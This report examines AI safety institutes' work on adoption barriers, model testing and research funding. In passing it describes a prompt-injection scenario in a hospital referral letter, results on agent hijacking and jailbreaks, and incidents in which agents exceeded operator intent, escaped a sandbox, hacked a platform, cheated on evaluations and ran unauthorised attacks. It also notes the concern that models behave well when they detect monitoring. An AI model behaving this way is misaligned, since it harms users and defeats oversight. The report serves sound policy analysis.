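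In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, counted over 80 substantive comments. The filers they list include Google, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, many security companies, and most of the main technology trade associations. JPMorgan Chase and two banking groups also filed, but the list contains no hospitals or schools. Their index of the questions each filer addressed shows the effect of the centre's advice. OpenAI and Docusign addressed other numbered questions under the first topic but not 1(c), while the Software & Information Industry Association and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, did address it. Many filers answered the topic as a whole.

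In May, the centre published its own account, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats is a barrier to adoption. Commenters also agreed that established cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting.

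That agreement should carry less weight because respondents knew which answer the centre expected. The centre had written in its request that security risks may "curb adoption", and NIST stated on a related page that they "hinder adoption today". Many respondents also sell products that address these risks. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, the identity company Okta wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities", GoDaddy proposed a naming service for agents based on internet domains, and Cognition, which makes coding agents, argued for isolating agents in virtual machines rather than in lighter containers. Any of these proposals may be good engineering, but they are poor evidence of how many organisations have put off buying an agent because of security.

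The comments are more useful on what the government should do. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to cover agents rather than build a new one. Riggs and colleagues report that commenters wanted government to, among other things, provide guidance on implementation, support information-sharing and promote standards, all of which the centre could do with its own staff. Shared infrastructure would need a larger budget. Google wanted benchmarks designed for agents, and Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities like the one that exists for ordinary software. Somebody would have to build and maintain these, so they are the closest the comments come to a list of investments.

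### Barriers to watching AI after it goes into use

Responsible adoption also requires an organisation to keep checking a system once it is running. In March 2026 the centre published its most detailed work on barriers, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, then held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts from universities and industry and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They expanded the literature to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks, taken from notes, by type of monitoring and type of problem.

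They define a barrier as a known obstacle to high-quality monitoring, and leave out measures of how far AI has spread. An organisation could face every barrier in the report and still use AI all day, only without knowing how well it works. Some of the problems apply to monitoring of every kind:

- **Methods.** Organisations have no trusted guidelines for monitoring, and what works depends heavily on the use. One participant wanted to know about commercial monitoring tools: "Has anyone assessed them?"
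- **Visibility.** Developers, hosts and users each have only part of the information. Staff may also put work questions to AI services on personal accounts, which their employer cannot see.
- **Pace.** Suppliers add new features faster than customers can check them, and human reviewers cannot keep up as the number of users grows.
- **Incentives.** Companies compete on speed and gain little by reporting incidents.
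- **Resources.** Monitoring needs money, computing power and experts who are hard to hire. Participants spoke of "making monitoring cheap enough to be practical".

Other problems are specific to one kind of monitoring. Organisations often lack a set of correct answers to compare a system's outputs with, which they need to tell whether it still works. They also have to notice drift, a gradual fall in performance as conditions change. Usually only unhappy users reply to automatic requests for feedback. In security, participants and researchers worried that a model might behave well because it detects the monitoring.

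The way people and systems affect each other came up more among participants than in the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject, which is a useful lead for a research funder. But they counted remarks and papers, not organisations, so the report does not show what share of hospitals or banks lacks the money to monitor AI. They also did not rank the barriers or estimate what removing any of them would cost.

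### What statistical agencies hear

Statistical agencies ask shorter questions of many more businesses, including those with no interest in AI. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million firms, originally asked whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. Bureau economists and academic colleagues found that, in replies from September 2023 to February 2024, the most common reason for not using AI was that it did not apply to the business. The bureau later widened the question to cover AI use in any business function, such as a builder's use of a chatbot to draft emails, and the reported rate of use rose sharply as a result.

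In March 2025, Britain's Office for National Statistics published comparable results for firms in 2023. The most common barrier was difficulty identifying activities or uses for AI (39%), followed by cost (21%) and a lack of AI expertise and skills (16%). In Canada, the share of businesses that had used AI to produce goods or services over the previous year doubled from 6.1% in the second quarter of 2024 to 12.2% in the second quarter of 2025. Canadian firms with no plans to use AI again most often told Statistics Canada that it was not relevant to what they did.

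Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, gets a different answer because it asks about barriers only at enterprises that have at least ten employees and have considered AI but do not use it. The possible reasons include cost, lack of expertise, incompatible equipment, poor data, privacy, unclear legal consequences and ethical concerns. With most uninterested firms excluded, lack of expertise is the most common reason given. Australia's adoption tracker, run by the National AI Centre, covers about 400 small and medium-sized firms a month and separates those that do not plan to use AI from those that do not know how they would use it.

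The Australian distinction is important because "not applicable" can mean two things. A roofing firm may have looked at AI and found nothing worth paying for, in which case there is no barrier that public money ought to remove. Or its owner may never have looked, and might change their mind after a demonstration by another roofer. Neither decision depends on better safety tests. The British wording, about difficulty in identifying uses, fits the second case better and suggests that advice and training would help.

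These answers are also becoming outdated. AI products have improved greatly since 2023, so fewer firms would now be right to say that AI is of no use to their business. As those firms start to consider AI seriously, the obstacles on Eurostat's list, such as lack of skills and legal uncertainty, will probably make up a larger share of the answers.

Commercial surveys are newer but much weaker. Deloitte and HKU's *AI Adoption in Enterprise* surveyed just over 100 senior executives and found that problems with organisation and carrying out projects mattered more than technical limits. Nearly half reported returns below their expectations. PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, surveyed 60 technology executives at American companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue and also concluded that the biggest obstacles were structural. It divided them equally among three groups of industries,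 so its findings on healthcare rest on 20 people.

A survey sponsor's business can also influence the results. Digital Realty, which rents out data-centre space, found that a lack of specialised infrastructure was a leading challenge, according to Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026). A data-centre company has a reason to ask about infrastructure in detail, and respondents can only choose from the problems listed. The finding may be right, but a government should not treat it as neutral evidence for subsidising data centres.

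### Does trust drive adoption?

The economic argument for the institutes depends on trust in AI leading to greater use. When the centre published its monitoring report, NIST called monitoring a crucial practice for "confident, wide-spread AI adoption". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also argued in its reply on agents that once developers deal with the deeper problems of security and trustworthiness, the public and businesses will "more confidently and readily adopt" agents. It presented this as a belief and gave no data in that sentence.

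Some surveys support the idea that distrust holds back adoption. Mousicos (2026) reported in *Data Security and Lack of Trust Among Top AI Concerns* that 82% of small-business owners in one study had met barriers to investing in AI, with data security and distrust among their main concerns. Eurostat's survey options on privacy and legal consequences are also partly about trust. But the most common answers in the British and American results concern usefulness, cost and skills. Distrust is a barrier for some firms, but the official figures do not show that it is the main one.

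Firms' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the claim. CIO Dive, a trade publication for technology managers, reported in January 2026 that many companies had adopted agents without fully understanding their flaws or planning for them. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption in the Workplace Accelerates, but Trust Gap Remains* (2026) described use rising while trust lagged behind. If distrust strongly limited adoption, this combination should be rare. Participants in the monitoring workshops also said that developers needed customers' backing to build monitoring features, since customers otherwise had no incentive to pay extra for them. Buyers who badly wanted assurance would presumably pay something for it. However, only a few people made these remarks, and buyers may decline to pay because they cannot tell good monitoring from bad.

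The two can be reconciled if trust affects how far an organisation goes with AI more than whether it starts. A school might let teachers draft worksheets with a chatbot, which carries little risk, but refuse to let an agent write to parents. Most surveys would count the school as an adopter and not record its refusal. The institutes' work on agents would matter most for uses like writing to parents, where a mistake does more damage and a person is less likely to catch it first.

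Watching what people choose would give better evidence than asking for their opinions. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered people money for accurate forecasts and had them choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. People who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. In a 2018 follow-up, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

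These experiments involved individuals and simple statistical models, not companies buying agents. But they suggest that an honest test could slow adoption for a while by publicising errors that buyers had not noticed, and that a buyer may care as much about being able to overrule a system as about how often it fails. No institute appears to have run the obvious experiment of giving evaluation results to some organisations before others and comparing what they buy. Until somebody does, the economic case for safety testing depends mostly on what people say they would do.

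### A hospital considers an agent

US health systems most often named immature AI tools as a barrier to adoption in a survey by Eric Poon and colleagues published in 2025, according to a summary on the commercial site OwnYourAI. Some 77% named immature tools, 47% financial concerns and 40% regulatory uncertainty, although 60% had already deployed automatic note-taking. Only 43 health systems took part.

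An institute could help most with the security problem. A referral letter to a hospital might contain hidden instructions for its AI agent to send the patient's file to an outside address. The hospital cannot easily test for this and has little reason to take the seller's word that the product is safe. The institute could develop a standard attack, run it against several products and publish how often each one fails. It could also advise on design. In the filings that Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed, several companies argued that agents need at least one fixed control outside the model, because researchers had got past models' own defences more than 90% of the time. At the hospital, this control could block any message to an address that isn't on an approved list, whatever the model outputs.

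Researchers at Princeton told NIST that agents in critical infrastructure would need to work between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time. If the hospital's agent handles 1,000 bookings a day, that range means anything from about one failure a day to one every hundred days. A shared method of measuring reliability would let the hospital compare products and decide which bookings a person should check. The hospital would still have to decide how many wrong bookings it can accept, because that is a medical and managerial decision that no institute can make for it.

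Monitoring is a barrier that an institute could only partly remove. The centre could publish the guideline that workshop participants asked for, explaining what to record and when a fall in performance should trigger a review. Hospitals would still need someone to read the records, and many small hospitals, unlike large ones, cannot hire that person. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, writes that rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients face the same attackers as large ones with "a fraction of the staff and capital". A legislature or health department would have to decide to provide money for staff or a shared service.

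The centre can do less about legal doubt, because courts and legislators decide whether the hospital or the supplier pays if the agent cancels a cancer patient's scan. But a voluntary standard could still have some effect. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that "Voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect", because courts may treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, and insurers and federal buyers may write it into their conditions. The hospital would then have a clearer idea of what it must do to defend itself.

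The same process could also create a new barrier. If NIST adopts one company's design for identifying agents, every other supplier has to build to it, and that company gains a lasting advantage. ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small developers. Wallsten and Oh Lam think one firm is unlikely to capture the standard for now, because the filers work in so many different parts of the industry. Even so, a hospital might end up with safer products but fewer to choose from, at higher prices.

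The remaining obstacles have little to do with an AI safety institute. The agent must connect to an old records system, the booking staff must agree to work with the agent, and the savings must exceed the price. If the hospital already books appointments cheaply and well, it has no good reason to buy the agent.

### Missing voices and slow answers

Consultations include only those who choose to take part. To join the listening sessions, a school had to hear about them, find someone to write a page to apply and spare an expert in buying or integrating AI. Schools with the worst skills shortages are the least likely to manage this. Firms that have never considered AI have no reason to apply, and firms that tried it and gave up may not want to describe the failure to a federal agency. Official surveys reach these organisations, but a respondent who ticks "cost" could mean the licence, the staff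 or the repairs to an old database. A sensible adviser would use the surveys to measure how common each barrier is and the workshops to learn how it works. The centre has not published anything that combines the two.

Confidentiality is a further difficulty. NIST promised to post all relevant comments on agents unchanged, which lets outsiders check the summary but discourages companies from admitting mistakes. Applicants to the listening sessions emailed their pages to the centre, so they could be franker, but outsiders cannot check whether the centre picked a fair sample or heard mostly from large institutions with something to promote.

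Speed matters because the products change so quickly. NIST has taken very different lengths of time to publish what it heard:

| Consultation | Input ended | Findings published | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops on monitoring | May 2025 | March 2026 | About ten months |
| Request for information on agents | 9 March 2026 | May 2026 | About two months |
| Workshop on AI incidents | 14 May 2026 | By 2 November 2026 | Under six months |
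| Listening sessions on adoption | April 2026 (planned) | Apparently nothing by early December 2026 | Over seven months so far |

The incident workshop, part of NIST's cybersecurity programme, had more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which the federal government has adopted in place of "AI", according to Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026).) The monitoring report took longest, and four of its eight authors had left NIST by the time it appeared. Some of the delay in this kind of work comes from outside the research. One workshop participant complained to Rao and colleagues that months can pass before an organisation approves even a study exempt from the usual rules on human subjects, or before a new recruit can start.

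NIST officials accept that standards develop slowly and say they are looking for ways to speed them up. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's international work on AI standards, told the May conference that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to test older predictive systems when agents arrived. Organisations still rely on those older systems, Dunietz said in remarks quoted by GovCIO Media, so NIST cannot drop them. A hurried standard can also do harm, because buyers, insurers and courts may rely on it for years.

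This is a good reason to take time over standards, which need testing and wide agreement, but a weaker reason to hold back a list of barriers. The centre can report that hospitals complain about old records systems before anyone has agreed on a solution, and it took only about two months to summarise the comments on agents.

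## What the institutes' tests of AI models show about safe use

Buyers choosing an AI model can already read many test results from the UK institute and the US centre. These results are good evidence of how models compare on set tasks and how easily an attacker can misdirect the models. They are weaker evidence that a product will be safe in a particular office or hospital, because the institutes mostly test models rather than the products built on them.

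### How a risk becomes a score

In July 2026 the UK institute (AISI) asked how long defenders have before the hacking skills of the best AI models become available without safeguards. Those models are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it privately, so the developer cannot watch its users or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models released before them.

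The next step is to build tasks. The institute used 70 short tasks in areas such as attacking websites and breaking codes, and graded them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit a technical person who knows little about security, while eight require at least ten years in the field. The institute also used simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. One of these, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

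The testers then run the models under fixed limits. In this case, each model had five attempts at every short task and ten at the network, with a cap on how much text it could process per attempt. In separate work, AISI found that raising this cap changes both the capability measured and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve.

Because a raw score means little without a baseline, the institute compared the models with older ones whose release dates were known and expressed the results in months. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one five months older. On the network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The institute therefore put recent open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

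The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks and because a model may stall either from poor hacking skills or from an inability to follow a long plan. It did not try especially hard to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly underrate them. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen. The institute does not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly.

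Finally, the institute reports the result to the developer, the government or the public. Publication can take far longer than the test, and a result is of little use to a buyer if it arrives after the next model has come out. A former State Department official wrote for Just Security that the US centre tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

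UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) only seven days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. They gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and scored how far each model got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, which the strongest models did on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

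On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models did so six and seven times. With so few attempts, its result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, by the standard exact calculation. Still, the one success shows that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network if someone directs it to and gives it a way in, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

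### How far behind, and at what?

The US centre often combines many subjects into one number, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ, and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The centre finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, then converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten.

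In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the model 800 points, compared with about 1,000 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, the scoring formula predicts success rates of about 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

The single number hides large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% on one set of school mathematics problems, the same as GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which tests how well a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. That gap should matter a great deal to a software company, though a tutoring service might reasonably ignore it.

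According to DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, but the centre found it closer to one released eight months earlier. The centre chose its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used problems that are not public. A model may have seen public problems in training, which can make it look better than it is. Testing like this is probably the clearest way an institute helps buyers, who would otherwise have only the seller's choice of tests.

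The estimates for the same two models vary with the tasks:

| Model | Tester | Tasks | Performed like | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US centre | Nine tests in five subjects | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK institute | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK institute | "The Last Ones" | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US centre | Tests in several subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
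| GLM-5.2 | US centre | Cyber tests | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK institute | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK institute | "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Under 7 months |

The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's cyber skills even though they used different tasks, which makes the finding more credible. In its first report on AI trends, published in December 2025, AISI had also used other organisations' data to estimate the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

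For most organisations, a lag of this size is no reason to reject an open model. A firm that was satisfied with a closed model last winter could get similar work from an open one by the summer and keep its data on its own machines. The cyber results matter more to firms as possible targets than as users of AI. Even a company that has never bought an AI product may face an attacker who has downloaded an open model, so it has a few months to fix weaknesses that only the best closed models can exploit today.

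### Security, language and price

The tests of whether outsiders can misdirect a model bear more directly on safe use. In September 2025 the US centre compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and announced the results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. In the simulation, the misdirected agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

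Lutnick concluded that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". That went well beyond the evidence, which covered one Chinese company, and later results weaken it further. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks the centre tried on GLM-5.2 worked. Automated attacks tailored to each model were less effective against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, but more effective than against the American closed models. The tailored attacks covered only one kind of malicious task. Still, the results show a large difference between two Chinese models, which a buyer who chose by nationality would have missed.

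GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how the request looked. It refused most of 30 requests with an obviously criminal purpose, but it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack step by step. A company that gives its staff such a model cannot rely on it to detect misuse. Since anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals, the company would have to add its own filters and monitoring.

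Test results can also vary by language. CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on politically sensitive questions and found that it agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when tested in Chinese but 7% in English. A travel company that serves customers in both languages would learn little about its Chinese service from an English test.

The findings on price have gone out of date fastest. In 2025 the centre found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July the UK institute reported that a full run at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. But the $1.19 is based on the price DeepSeek advertises for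 its own service. A firm that wants an open model for privacy will run it elsewhere, and should work out what that would cost before assuming it will save money.

### Why a model's score does not settle whether a product is safe

A capability test measures what a model can do, preferably at its best. In these tests, the US centre used versions of the American closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, because refusals would have hidden some of what they could do. Customers get those models with the safeguards on. A product also includes instructions from the company that built it, tools, access to records, and perhaps a person who approves its actions. Any of these can make the product safer or more dangerous than the model's score suggests.

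An accountancy firm might want an agent to read emailed invoices and prepare payments. A model that is easy to hijack might be acceptable if the agent can pay only approved suppliers and a clerk checks each new bank account. If the agent can send any sum to anyone, even a model that resists nearly every known attack could do serious damage. The firm can use the published hijacking rate to judge how much it has to rely on these other controls, but not whether they work.

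Small changes in set-up can change a model's score. The centre ran a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and warns that the developer's online service may give different results, especially on security. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower when the questions left out wording that Z.ai recommends. Its score on the browser flaws was 21.4% in the centre's assessment of 8 July and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. A difference of a few points is not a good reason to choose one model over another.

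The test conditions also differ from those of a working network. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off an alarm, and a route to the end that its builders deliberately included. A real company might stop the same attack early, or it might also have no defenders.

The accountancy firm would have to repeat the institutes' method on the finished product to learn whether its agent is safe. It could collect old invoices, plant hidden instructions in some, run them all through the agent and compare its mistakes with those of the current staff. If the agent made no wrong payment in 300 representative trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, which may be too much for a firm that pays thousands of invoices a month. The firm would have to test again whenever the supplier changed the model. It could avoid supplier changes by running its own copy of an open-weight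 model, which nobody else can change.

Few small firms will do all this, and the institutes cannot do it for each of them. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the most capable available, which left out many of the cheaper models that businesses use for routine work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute help set requirements for assurance in critical uses, and that the country's accreditation body then certify private firms that meet them. Some of the tools for this already exist. The UK institute gives away its testing software, Inspect, which the US centre used for its tests of GLM-5.2.

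### Gaps in the tests

The UK institute thinks testing has fallen behind. In October 2026 it published guidance for developers, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026), which warns that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. Risks now emerge earlier, while a company is still developing a model. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as addressing gaps in the cycles of training and evaluation. The institutes have specialised in testing models shortly before release, which is too late to prevent harm during development.

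In September 2026, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about incidents that summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute. Agents had gone beyond what their operators intended, and one had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. All the cases arose in testing or development, some with safeguards deliberately reduced, so they do not show that an ordinary office product would behave in the same way. Narayan also said that ordinary security measures and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. But the affected organisations had met their countries' security standards, which suggests that a firm cannot count on avoiding the risk by not adopting AI.

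AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents with internet access acted against real people during a cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could resume most of its evaluations only around the start of October, after it had tightened internet access and begun to monitor tests as they ran.

Models can also raise their scores by cheating, which AISI reported in July in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds a stored answer instead of solving the problem, for instance, its score overstates its skill, and testers have to read through its actions to notice. Newer models can also behave worse than older ones. In September the institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised software supply chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A firm that upgrades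 its agent to a more capable model therefore cannot assume that last year's safety checks still hold.

The UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

### Access by consent

An institute needs the developer's help to study a model's risks before release. Companies have given the UK institute early versions of models, such as a snapshot of Opus 4.5 before its release in November 2025, and have let it attack the systems they use internally to monitor their AI. The institute works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft under voluntary arrangements.

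If a developer refuses to give an institute access before release, the institute can only test the model once the public has it too, and with the safeguards on, as any customer would. The problem is smaller for open-weight models, which the institute can download once the weights are released. The US centre's difficulty has been partly practical. In early 2026, NIST looked for contractors who could host newly released open models quickly and keep none of the test data, according to CDO Magazine's *NIST Seeks Industry Partners to Host Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

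In September 2026 the UK institute lost its early access to new models for 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing press reports, write that the White House had asked the leading developers to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews.

On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents had hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan's statement three days later did not announce a power to demand access. In October a second committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with the institute (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*,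 2026).

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for statutory access to models in November, as one of its proposals for closing ten gaps in British AI safety policy. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), it argued that companies' goodwill does not guarantee access to models before release or disclosure of incidents, and does not settle what happens when the institute judges a model dangerous and the company disagrees. The committee also repeated the economic argument for safety work and said that recent incidents had damaged trust in AI.

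The argument for voluntary cooperation rests mainly on its results. The UK government says AISI's close relationships with developers have helped it get problems fixed. In one project, AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic tested protections against biological misuse from end to end and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new jailbreaks that worked across many requests. Such work needs the companies' engineers to explain their systems and fix them afterwards. A company under a legal order could hand over only the model and send every question through its lawyers. In the October guidance, AISI said it was not seeking to impose requirements and hoped that shared good practice could later inform formal standards.

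This is a strong argument for keeping cooperation but a weaker one against a legal minimum, because the successes come from companies that chose to take part and don't show how to deal with a company that refuses. A law could require companies to give the institutes access to a model by a set date before release, and leave deeper joint work voluntary. Some companies might then share less than they do now, but they would still have a reason to want flaws in their models found before criminals find them.

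A British law would also have limits. The committee acknowledges that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could perhaps make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give it some control over closed services but very little over weights anyone can download. The law might not have prevented the September interruption either. An American developer facing a legal duty in Britain and a contrary request from its own government could have delayed the British release until the White House had finished.

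## How the institutes choose which safety research to fund

The UK institute has done the most to fund outside research, with three grant programmes since 2024. It has persuaded companies, charities and other governments to contribute to the largest. The Canadian institute makes its outside grants through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Singapore has produced an international list of research subjects with no fund attached.

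### From a safety argument to a call for proposals

Alignment research is about getting AI systems to do what people intend and remain under human control. In May 2025 the UK institute's alignment team explained how it finds problems to fund. It starts by sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for a system that does not exist yet. Each claim the argument relies on that nobody can support today becomes a research problem, and the team looks for people in the right field to work on it.

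Its first example was debate, a method in which two copies of an AI argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge. A safety case that relies on debate needs the honest copy to win. Whether the honest copy wins is partly a question in computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. The institute therefore has a reason to fund mathematicians who have never worked on AI. The method also accounts for the breadth of the resulting agenda, which a forum post, *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, called "surprisingly theoretical / broad".

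UK AISI publishes its open problems and then invites bids. According to its *Grants*, the institute particularly welcomed Challenge Fund proposals in its priority areas and wanted research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding". One of its researchers then spent about two weeks helping each shortlisted applicant revise the full proposal. The institute can therefore influence a project both before anyone applies and after shortlisting.

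The earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants were meant to address a different gap. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* argued that AI's risks depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model itself.

### What the programmes paid for

| Programme | Announced total | Size of each award | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | £4 million at first, planned to reach £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 | 20 |
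| Challenge Fund (UK) | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Apparently no public list |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | Over £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 |
| Catalyst Projects, 2025 (Canada) | C$1 million | C$100,000 | 10 |
| Solution Networks, 2025 (Canada) | C$1.4 million | C$700,000 | 2 |
| Canadian grants within the Alignment Project, 2026 | C$660,000 for the first year | C$165,000 a year | 4 |
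| Catalyst Projects, 2026 (Canada) | Over C$1 million | About C$125,000 or more on average | 8 |

Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives both totals for the Systemic grants. Twenty awards of up to £200,000 each cannot exceed £4 million, so spending the rest of the planned money would have required a later round, and none appears to have opened. According to UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, more than 150 outside reviewers narrowed over 300 applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute made the final choice. The winners included a company working on the oversight of language models in clinics, the Health and Safety Executive's research centre, and a team studying how workplaces can counter AI risks.

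The UK government launched the Challenge Fund in March 2025. At the stated award sizes, its £5 million would pay for 25 to 100 projects. The institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after researchers report on milestones. A university can easily cover its expenses until the money arrives, but a small charity may struggle to pay staff.

The Alignment Project is much larger. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million. Amazon Web Services also pledged up to £5 million in computing credits, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The first backers included the Canadian institute, Anthropic, CIFAR and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined later.

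UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The recipients work in eight countries, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Among them, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives might keep AI systems in check, including what a system should remember or forget. Two Stanford physicists, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, are testing a training method that could have more predictable results.

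Few results are available so far. The Systemic projects should have finished during 2026, but UK AISI does not seem to have published a joint account of their findings, and most Alignment Project grants are still in their first year. When the institute announced the 60 winners in February 2026, it said applications for another round would open that summer. By August, however, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely", although the institute expects to run other academic grants.

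### One grant, from gap to project

The Alignment Project's first call for proposals closed on 10 September 2025, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. The institute wanted ways to reduce the "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems". Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta proposed work on failures so rare that ordinary testing never catches them.

The difficulty is easy to calculate. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%, which works out at about

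n = 3 / p.

This is why the accountancy firm's 300 error-free invoices could rule out only error rates above about 1%. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 trials without a failure.

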